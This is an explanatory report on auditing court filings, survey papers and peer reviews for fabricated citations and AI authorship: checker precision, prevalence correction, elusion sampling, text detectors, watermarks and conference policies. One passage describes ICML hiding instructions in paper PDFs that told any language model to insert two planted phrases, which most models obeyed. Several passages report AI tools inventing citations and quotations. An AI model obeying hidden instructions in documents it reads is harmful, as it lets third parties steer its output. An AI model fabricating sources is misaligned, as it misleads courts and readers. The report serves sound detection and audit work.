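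Most of the altered citations included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page, so an ordinary text search would have exposed the error. Auditors should use a text search for quotations and save the AI model for claims in the author's own words.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. With this prompt, the models caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations, as these results for briefs show.

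| Model | Wrong pages caught, ordinary prompt | Sound citations flagged, ordinary prompt | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Sound citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |

The strict prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 most, raising recall by 23 points and the false-alarm rate by fewer than two. For the other two models, recall and the false-alarm rate rose by about the same amount. In an archive where sound citations far outnumber false ones, that would add many more false alarms than correct detections.

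The true recall may be somewhat higher than these figures, because the legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time and some of the substituted pages may support the point by chance. The figures also cover only one kind of misrepresentation, citing the wrong page of the right case. Verma's early tests suggest that models are even worse at detecting when an author has swapped one case for another that discusses or criticises it.

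### Relevant sources left out

A brief can mislead a court without containing a false citation. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a decision that binds the court. A New York judge has observed that AI-generated filings often ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from a client's earlier filings.

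The checking procedure starts from citations already in the document, so, as Williams argues, finding omissions reliably would mean redoing the research. That would be far too slow for a whole archive, but a court could ask an experienced lawyer to do it for a small random sample of briefs.

An easier method is to compare each brief with the opponent's brief and the judge's decision. If both rely on a binding case that the brief never mentions, a reader can ask whether the brief should have cited it. This method will miss any case that everyone overlooked, and it will flag some that the author had good reason to leave out. Lawyers can choose their supporting authorities, but American ethics rules require them to disclose binding decisions that go directly against their client if the other side has not.

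## Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

A checker that wrongly flags even a small share of sound citations can make an archive look far worse than it is. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported in January that a program could find no publication for 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models. İlter withdrew the figure in November. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

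### How 17% became 0.14%

The January program extracted 5,514 citations from PDF files, looked up their identifiers and searched two databases for their titles. It scored each title from 0 to 100 for similarity to its closest match and labelled 939 citations, most of those that scored below 50, as "phantoms". The paper argued that the true rate was probably higher, because another 32.3% of the checks were inconclusive. It also projected that if each generation of surveys copied from the last, half of all sound citations would be gone in under four generations.

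A reader's question led İlter to trace the 939 phantoms back to the source files from which the authors had produced their PDFs.

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that an automatic lookup confirmed | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty detail, web pages and similar sources, or references that nobody had checked | 42 |
| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
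| Text that matched no reference, probably pieces of tables and captions | 208 |

One cause of the program's mistakes was the pattern it used to recognise DOIs. Software that extracts text from a PDF often drops the space after a DOI, and the pattern allowed letters, colons and slashes, so the program included the next words in the DOI. One identifier ended in "URLhttps://doi.org/". Such lookups failed, and the program recorded the identifiers as invented. Of the 154 citations it listed as broken links, 116 had stray text attached and 33 were missing their endings. Titles that had lost their spaces also failed to match.

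The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which held a third of all the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones. It missed the other four fabrications too, and all of its hundreds of flags were false alarms.

İlter tested the program's cut-offs on 100 hand-checked citations. If 0.14% of citations are fabricated, a sample of 100 will usually contain none, so the test could not show whether the program would detect one. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 16.0% to 18.0%, accounted only for sampling error, so it did not reflect the program's mistakes either.

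The interval for the corrected rate is 0.08% to 0.25%. It should be somewhat wider, because it treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers.

The re-audit's program made mistakes too. Only five of the 49 references it first flagged as suspect were fabricated, and it left eight other fabrications off that list. İlter found those eight by reviewing references that the program had given a milder label, such as a partial match. Counting all 49 as fabricated would have given a rate of 0.54%, nearly four times the final rate.

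### Chimeric references

Many of the 13 were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, an entry might name a real method, such as ContrastiveMix, but give it a new title, different authors and a plausible conference. A reader who knows the field will recognise the method and the conference, and the DOI may begin with the right publisher's prefix.

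Programs have trouble with chimeric references for the same reason. The title of a chimeric reference can score between 50 and 85 for similarity to the real title, which many tools treat as a minor discrepancy. Comparing the authors helps only if the title search finds the real work, and for five of the chimeric references it did not. Two others had the correct preprint number of the paper they distorted, so a checker that tested only the number would have passed them.

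A stricter cut-off for title similarity makes the checker reject more valid citations. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested three cut-offs on 115 citations. At 80% similarity, 21% of the citations were invented ones that the checker accepted. At 95%, the checker recognised only 82.4% of the valid ones, because small differences such as a missing subtitle ruled out a match.

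Seven of the 13 fabrications İlter identified were in one paper and four were in another. The same invented co-authors appeared on different entries, so whoever compiled each reference list probably used the same unreliable method for several entries. İlter considers a language model a plausible but unproven source, because an author citing from memory or a faulty reference manager could produce some of the same errors. Whatever the cause, an auditor who confirms one chimeric reference should check the rest of that list by hand.

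Some references that look chimeric are real references with damaged details. One paper attributed a real *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", who was not one of its writers. The feature's illustrator is Pawel Jońca, so the name probably came from automatically collected data. İlter did not count the reference as fabricated.

### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the archive as well as on the checker. Let p be the prevalence of false citations, Se the checker's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, which is the share of sound citations that it leaves unflagged. The checker correctly flags a share Se × p of all citations and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), so:

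Precision = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

Benchmarks often omit specificity, but an auditor can estimate it from the other figures. On LePhantomCite, the legal test described in the previous section, Claude Code had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. The full set contains 1,107 false citations and 3,392 sound ones. At that recall, Claude Code would catch about 695 of the false ones. Those would make up 76.1% of its flags, so it would also raise about 218 false alarms. That is 6.4% of the sound citations, which gives a specificity of about 93.6%. The estimate is approximate because Liu and colleagues scored segments of text, which can be longer or shorter than one citation.

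In an archive of 10,000 citations, of which 100 are false, Claude Code would flag about 63 of the false citations and 637 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

| Share of citations that are false | Precision of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Precision of GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, as in the benchmark | 76.1% | 40.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
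| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Even 1% may be too high for many archives. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that usually fewer than 1% of the references in papers at four leading AI and security conferences were fabricated.

Tools that check scientific references have the same problem. If 1% of the references in an archive were faulty, only about 2% of the flags from either RefChecker or HalluCiteChecker would be correct, based on the rates in Badalova and Mayr's test. The Decoder reports that in another test, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

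For very rare errors, even an excellent checker isn't good enough to use alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, gives the example of a violation found in 0.1% of items. A checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items will produce about as many wrong flags as correct ones.

A checker with low precision can still be useful. In the archive, it would cut the reading from 10,000 citations to 700. But an auditor who counted every flag as an error would report an error rate of 7% instead of 1%.

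### Estimating prevalence from the flags

If the auditor knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, the same arithmetic can run backwards. The share of citations that the checker flags, q, is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which its inventors published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

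Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 80% flags 2% of an archive's citations.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.89% |
| 99.0% | 1.27% |
| 98.5% | 0.64% |
| 98.0% | 0% |
| 97.5% | −0.65%, which is impossible |

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity determines whether the corrected estimate shows any problem in the archive. Sensitivity matters much less. At 98.5% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.64% to 0.85%.

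Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If the auditor tests the checker on 1,000 sound citations and it passes 98.5%, the margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points either way, a range that covers most of the table. Reducing that margin to 0.25 points would take about 9,100 sound citations. An auditor who had checked that many by hand, drawn at random from the archive, could get a better estimate by counting the false ones than by using the formula. When errors are rare, the correction is therefore more useful as a warning about the flag count than as a substitute for checking citations by hand.

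*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid tests for HIV were positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

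A negative result means that the figures are inconsistent, usually because the specificity is too low or comes from a different kind of document. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. To calculate a confidence interval, it resamples its papers 10,000 times, each time randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity within their likely error. A court could do the same with briefs, and the interval would then account for both the uncertainty in the checker's accuracy and the clustering of errors within a brief.

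The sensitivity and the flag rate also have to use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the patterns of error in conversations with customer-service agents. The study describes its correction as only a rough illustration, because it applies a sensitivity for patterns to a flag rate for single turns of conversation. An auditor would make the same mistake by combining LePhantomCite's sensitivity with the share of briefs flagged. In one of the study's data sets the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the prevalence of errors from its flag rate.

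The checker's accuracy can also differ between groups of filers. A checker that relies on a free database will raise more false alarms about lawyers who cite unpublished decisions, so Edwards and colleagues' advice to correct each group's results using that group's own error rates applies here.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels. If the checker is equally accurate on both years' filings, the false alarms largely cancel out:

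p₂ − p₁ = (q₂ − q₁) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a checker with 80% sensitivity flags 1.4% of citations from 2019 and 2.0% from 2025, the actual share of non-existent citations rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point, whether the checker's specificity is 98.6% or 99.5%. The older filings can also be used to estimate specificity with little extra work, since nearly every 2019 citation flagged as non-existent is a false alarm. But if more of the 2019 briefs are poor scans, the checker will make more mistakes on them, and the comparison will understate the rise.

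*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, called PPI++, that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The auditor checks a random sample by hand and uses the program's flags only to adjust the result:

Estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the archive − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose 0.8% of the citations in the sample are false, and the checker flags 2.5% of the sample but only 2.0% of the archive. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of false citations than the archive, so the auditor lowers the estimate by λ times the difference between the two flag rates, choosing λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a checker with 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, λ would be about 0.25, giving an estimate of 0.68%. This checker would save the auditor only about a fifth of the hand checks.

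### Checking what the program did not flag

Checking every flagged citation by hand removes false alarms but gives no information about the errors the program missed. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted about 742,000 citations from computational linguistics papers and checked only the suspicious ones by hand, so they describe their count as a lower bound.

In electronic discovery, each side in a lawsuit searches its emails and files for documents it must give to the other. To estimate how many relevant documents the search missed, that side can then draw a random sample from the null set, the documents the search left out, and count the relevant ones. *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018) defines "elusion" as the share of the null set that is relevant.

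The same test works for citations. Suppose a program flags 2,000 of a court's 40,000 filings, and readers confirm that 200 of the flagged filings contain a false citation. The readers then check a random 1,000 of the 38,000 unflagged filings.

| Group | Filings | Checked by readers | Bad filings found | Estimated bad filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 38,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 76 |

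The estimate is 276 bad filings, or 0.69% of the archive, including 76 that the program missed. The 76 is very uncertain because it is based on only two bad filings that readers found in a sample of 1,000. Its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 9 to 274, so the program may have caught between 42% and 96% of the bad filings. Even if the readers had found none in the sample, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 114 missed filings.

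A low elusion rate can be misleading, as a test in a real patent suit shows. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (Favro, 2023), Deal Genius had produced 54 emails from one round of searches. It then checked 2,397 of the documents left out and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. But the null set contained 662,502 documents, so Favro, the special master (an official who handles disputes for the judge), estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, nearly ten times as many as the search had produced. The uncertainty is large here too, with a range of roughly 70 to 2,000 documents.

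One further search term then turned up 28 relevant documents. The random sample had about a nine in ten chance of missing all 28, but Favro took their absence from it as a sign that the test was unreliable. The test had worked as well as it could with a sample too small to locate a few hundred documents among 660,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) notes more generally that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall.

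An elusion test also misses mistakes by the human reviewers. Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in such disputes, gives an invented example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software has set aside 4 million more. A sample of those 4 million suggests 80,000 are relevant, which puts recall at 76%. But if the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents and wrongly accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, recall is only 37%. Forrest also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test estimated recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection estimated it at 64%.

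Gilbert (2018) set out a better procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Parties using such software had to sample 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that a person had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then coded all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), Express Scripts proposed a similar test in 2025 that left out documents that had been through quality control, but the judge ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method instead.

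In the court example, the auditor would add the 1,800 flagged filings that readers cleared. If readers recheck 500 of these and find five bad ones, the first readers probably missed about 18 in total. The auditor should mix these filings with the others, because readers may check a filing less carefully if they know a colleague has already cleared it.

Auditors can also split the unflagged group and sample its parts at different rates. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted, made up of all 11 that a second AI model disputed and 89 of the other 289. This is a good way to find errors, but the results need to be weighted by the size of each group. Pooling them without weights would have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

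Using another program instead of a reader is riskier. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) asked an AI model with web search to recheck 75 references that its own program had marked as fabricated, and eight turned out to be real. The study describes its fabrication rates as conservative, but false alarms would make them too high. The model also confirmed all 75 references that the program had matched most confidently. Even if the model made no mistakes, finding no errors in a sample of 75 is consistent with an error rate of up to 4%.

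### Testing the human readers

All these corrections treat the reader's decisions as correct. In İlter's re-audit, one person made all 326 decisions. For 280 of them, İlter relied on the record the program had found and on knowledge of the field, without a separate search. Those were mostly easier cases, but nobody has measured how many of the 280 decisions were wrong.

A strict written rule helps. Denny and colleagues called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it contained details they could show were invented. This standard protects authors who cite obscure works, though it will miss some fabrications.

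Having two people judge the same claims separately shows how clear the rule is. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, two annotators agreed on 72% of their judgements about whether engineering claims were factual, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.39. A court that gets such a result in its pilot should rewrite the rule before starting the audit.

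Two readers can help estimate how many errors both missed. If one finds 18 false citations in a set of briefs, the other finds 16, and 12 are on both lists, the second reader has caught two-thirds of what the first found. If the second reader also caught two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 16 ÷ ⅔, or 24. Together they found 22, so both missed about two. The true number missed is probably higher, because careful readers are likely to miss the same errors.

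If reading every document twice is impractical, the auditor can plant known errors among the documents. If readers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%. Planted errors also keep readers alert when nearly every citation they check is sound. They don't measure false alarms, so the auditor also needs to include citations known to be genuine, some of them hard to find.

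The result is only useful if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) created 2,500 fake references by altering the titles, authors and other details of real ones, and collected another 467 fake references from actual papers. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 1,809 of the created fakes and 338 of the collected ones, or 72.4% of each. The matching rates are encouraging, but they come from one tool, and equal averages can hide differences between types of error. A court should copy the kinds of error found in its own pilot, including false quotations attributed to real cases and citations that combine parts of several cases. It should plant them only in working copies and keep a list of them so that none ends up in the official record.

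## Text detectors, peer reviews and proof of AI authorship

A fabricated citation shows that a document is wrong, but not who or what wrote it. To find out, an auditor may be tempted to use a text detector, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a passage. Detectors are most attractive for documents with few citations to check, such as peer reviews, in which scientists assess each other's papers. Peer reviews are well studied because two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, tried to police AI use in tens of thousands of reviews for their 2026 meetings.

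### How text detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers, including Pangram, a commercial detector that researchers have used on peer reviews. To build a classifier, developers collect passages written by people and by language models, label each one, and adjust the program until it can tell the two kinds apart. The classifier learns whatever differences appear in those examples, so it may do worse on a new model's output or on an unfamiliar kind of document.

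Other detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and tends to choose likely ones, so its text is often more predictable than a person's. The detector runs the passage through a model of its own and calculates the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ))

N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4; at one in fifty, it is 50. A low perplexity suggests AI authorship, but people write predictable text too, especially when they have a small vocabulary or follow a set form. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) lists several variants, including detectors that make small changes to a passage and measure how the probabilities change.

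A watermark is a statistical pattern that the company running the model adds as the model writes. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word determine which words count as "green" at each point, and the model leans towards those. Someone with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is:

z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

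The watermark test counts "green" words, which should make up about half of unmarked text. If 130 of 200 words are green, the z-score is 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. In a 20-word passage, the same share, 13 green words, would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The test is useless if the company never added a watermark, and heavy rewriting can remove one.

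None of these methods tests whether a passage is true, because none compares it with anything outside the text. An accurate summary and an invented court case from the same model can get the same score, and the methods may not flag a quotation that a person made up.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Raising the score needed for a flag lowers this rate but makes the detector miss more AI text. Evaluators therefore measure how much AI text a detector catches at a fixed false-positive rate. When Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025) fixed the rate at 1%, some detectors caught none of the AI text in certain tests. The best commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages.

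Detectors have often mistaken the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays. All seven wrongly flagged the same 20% or so, compared with about 3% if their mistakes had been independent. Because detectors tend to make the same mistakes, checking a text with a second one offers less protection than it appears to.

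Newer classifiers may treat second-language writers more fairly, and an institution can check this by testing them on documents from its own archive that predate ChatGPT's release. If a detector flags none of 3,000 old reviews, the rule of three puts its false-positive rate on such reviews below about 0.1%. The auditor should test short reviews separately and, where the archive allows, reviews by second-language writers.

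Testing a detector on old documents can't show how it handles text that a person wrote and AI then polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Saha and colleagues of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently labelled polished reviews as AI-written. Saha and colleagues warn that at the scale of a large conference, even a low false-positive rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations.

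Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English. The other writes every word of the review personally but pastes the confidential manuscript into a public chatbot. Most conferences allow the first practice and forbid the second, yet a detector would be more likely to flag the first review. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want detectors to estimate whether someone broke a particular rule, and to state how uncertain the estimate is, instead of reporting "AI detected". Such an estimate would be more useful to a conference, but much of the evidence it requires lies outside the text.

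### Estimating the AI-written share of a collection

It is possible to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote without deciding who wrote any one document. A different team led by Liang did this for peer reviews in 2024, using word frequencies. Chatbots of the time overused certain words, such as "commendable" and "meticulous". The researchers measured how often words appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT and in reviews that they had a model write. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the recent reviews, by choosing the α that gives the largest value of:

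L(α) = Σ ln[(1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ)]

Here, xᵢ is a piece of text from the collection, P(xᵢ) is its probability in human writing, Q(xᵢ) is its probability in AI writing, and α is the share of the collection that AI wrote.

A simplified example with one word shows why this works. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human-written reviews and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 300 of 10,000 recent reviews, or 3%, the AI-written share is:

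α = (3% − 1%) / (11% − 1%) = 20%

The margin of error from sampling is only about 3 percentage points. But the word is poor evidence against any one reviewer. Of the 300 reviews that contain it, 220 are by AI and 80 are by people who chose the word themselves. It is also missing from 1,780 of the 2,000 AI-written reviews. Someone making the estimate for the collection can subtract the expected number of innocent uses without knowing which ones they are, but someone accusing a reviewer has to know whether that reviewer's use was innocent.

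The estimate depends on how well its reference texts represent current human and AI writing. If people have picked up the word from chatbots, and 2% of human-written reviews now contain it, the same 300 reviews imply an AI share of 11% rather than 20%. Newer models may also use the word less. Anyone repeating the method needs new samples from the models reviewers were using at the time, but has no source of recent human writing that is as certain to be free of AI text.

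Liang's team estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. Babker (2026) notes in *AI-assisted peer review* that this figure excludes spell-checking and light editing, and that it was higher when reviewers reported less confidence in their judgement. *Gen-Review* (2025) cites another early estimate, based on the detector GPTZero, that AI had helped with perhaps 15% of the reviews for ICLR 2024.

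More recent figures are higher. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a Pangram analysis of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. Pangram classified over 21% as AI-generated and another 39% as edited or partly written by AI. Bradley Emi, a co-founder of the company that makes Pangram, did the analysis. He labelled each review and added up the results, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier estimates of modified text.

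Some mistakes by Pangram wouldn't change the total much. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written reviews and caught every AI-written one, the true share would be about 20% instead of 21%. But people would have written about 600 of the flagged reviews.

### Accusing one reviewer

Suppose a conference runs 10,000 reviews through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human-written text. As with citation checkers, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong when fewer of the reviews are AI-written.

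| AI-written reviews | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

In the third row, the conference would accuse more innocent reviewers than guilty ones, but it could still estimate the total correctly. The detector flags 1.79% of the reviews, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%, the true share.

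Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia apply the same detector to a hypothetical conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break the rules. If the conference lowered its threshold until the false-positive rate reached 5%, it would flag 990 innocent authors and at least 160 guilty ones, so about six in seven of those flagged would be innocent.

Detectors flag more innocent reviewers when the rules allow AI polishing. In the first row of the table, suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 honest reviewers had AI correct their English, and the detector flags 20% of such reviews. It would then flag 650 innocent reviewers instead of 80: 600 who polished their text and 50 who did not. A vendor's false-positive rate of 1%, measured on untouched human writing, would not reflect this increase.

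### What ICLR and ICML did

ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written papers and poor reviews, ICLR promised in its *Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* to use detectors only to decide what people should look at. Because of the risk of false positives, the organisers would act against a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

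ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes how the organisers ran two detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews. If both detectors rated a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the scientist overseeing that group of papers. The chair could treat this as one sign of low quality, like excessive brevity. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly marked as poor will lose their place in future years. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgements but used AI to write them up.

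The organisers were stricter about invented references in the papers themselves, because people can check references. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references, and the organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, though authors could appeal.

ICML assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the conference caught people who broke the ban by using instructions hidden in the papers instead of analysing the style of reviews. For each paper, it drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

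Honest reviewers are very unlikely to use both phrases by chance. If an ordinary review happened to contain 100 phrases from the list, the chance that these included both of the paper's phrases would be about one in 2.9 million, so the conference could expect no false matches among its roughly 80,000 reviews. People also inspected every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

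The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. Agarwal and colleagues did not use ordinary text detectors, and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions.

The hidden instructions gave strong evidence against the people they caught but missed most AI use. Anyone who knew about them could avoid being caught, and Agarwal and colleagues say the trap was public for almost the entire review period. Kim and colleagues provide two other measures from the same conference.

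| Evidence from reviewers under ICML's ban | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviews containing the planted phrases | 795, about 1% of all ICML reviews |
| Survey respondents who said they had used a language model | 22.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not rate as human-written | 47.8% |

The figures use different units, and the first is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI. Even so, the gaps are large. The survey was anonymous but voluntary, and it came after ICML had rejected hundreds of papers over the rule, so some people may have been reluctant to admit breaking it. Pangram's figure may include false positives and reviews that AI only partly wrote. It may also include permitted uses, since the ban made an exception for inadvertent AI use in spelling and grammar checkers.

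Pangram's results are more convincing for comparing the two policies. It rated 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. Unless its false-positive rate differed between the two groups, the ban probably reduced AI use, even though many reviewers ignored it. Kim and colleagues also found that 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using AI in at least one way the policy prohibited, such as asking a model to find a paper's weaknesses. Pangram could not have distinguished those reviewers from the ones who followed the rules.

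A wrong accusation can affect a reviewer beyond one conference. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers keep the names of people who break the rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. Hidden instructions in papers provide strong enough evidence for such a penalty, but an auditor of an old archive can use them only if the conference planted them before reviewers read the papers and kept a list of the phrases.

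### Other evidence of origin

Some AI text contains traces of the software that produced it. Text copied from ChatGPT has sometimes included "oaicite", part of a code that ChatGPT uses to attach sources to its answers. Links copied from ChatGPT may carry a tag that identifies it as the referring website. A text search can find these markers across a whole archive with little effort.

A marker is good evidence that someone copied that passage or link from a chatbot, but the author may have written the rest of the document without a chatbot. A marker also doesn't show that the source is fake, since chatbots use these codes to link to real web pages. The absence of markers is only weak evidence that no chatbot was used, because an author can delete them or use a tool that leaves none.

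Admissions are usually stronger evidence, and can explain how the error arose. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the judge discovered non-existent cases while researching the citations. The lawyer then declared that he had used AI to draft the memorandum, and said he had given the program real, published cases from his own research. If so, an auditor who found genuine research notes in his file might have wrongly concluded that AI played no part.

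The person who signs a document may not know how others prepared it. In an Ohio criminal case, *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), a lawyer accused a prosecutor of making inflammatory statements that do not appear in the trial transcript. The lawyer later admitted that a staff member had used AI tools, which had invented the quotations. An auditor should therefore ask everyone who worked on a document, not only the signer.

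A version history, the record of changes that many word processors keep, can show whether a paragraph was added sentence by sentence or all at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a writer may paste in old notes or retype a chatbot's answer. The history is most useful when it shows a false citation being added, because the auditor can then ask what the author was working from at the time.

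Logs of prompts and answers are better still, since they can contain the false claim itself, but they have to be made when the record is written. In the New York trust dispute, an expert who had checked his damages figures with Copilot could not remember what he had typed. According to Charlotin, the court tried the calculation in Copilot and got different answers. Rerunning a prompt years later, on a newer model, would be even less informative.

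Institutions can log the use of AI tools they provide. The NeurIPS conference lets reviewers use only a language model it has approved, and only on certain papers. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that this records use that would otherwise be invisible, without monitoring the reviewer's own computer. The log can't record the use of other tools. More intrusive monitoring, such as logging every keystroke, would expose confidential work, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that it would replace one governance failure with another.

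Some American police forces use programs that turn body-camera audio into the first draft of a report, which the officer then edits. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that a leading product, Axon's Draft One, did not save the original draft. If the final report contains a false statement, a defence lawyer therefore cannot tell from the document whether it came from the AI or the officer.

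California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI program and which recordings it worked from. The report must state that AI wrote some or all of it, and the officer must sign to confirm that its facts are correct. With these records, an auditor can compare the recording, the AI draft and the final report to find where an error appeared. For reports from before 2026, the AI draft will often be missing.

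Disclosure statements are easier to collect but depend on the author's honesty. The federal court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief since December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such rules. The lawyer must state either that no generative AI program helped draft the document or that a person checked all the text it generated. A false certificate can itself be misconduct, so an auditor has a specific statement to test. But a disclosure doesn't show whether the citations are real, as Macintosh Zheng notes of a similar rule in Canada's Federal Court. A missing disclosure also doesn't show that an author worked without AI. At ICML, more than a fifth of respondents who were banned from using AI admitted ignoring a promise not to use it.

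### How much proof is enough

The evidence an institution needs depends on what it plans to do. In American civil cases, a party usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while disciplinary bodies often demand clear and convincing evidence. The same score from the same detector might meet the civil standard in one archive but not in another, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many reviews are AI-written. In the example, 95% of flags are correct when 2,000 reviews are AI-written, but only 45% are correct when 100 are.

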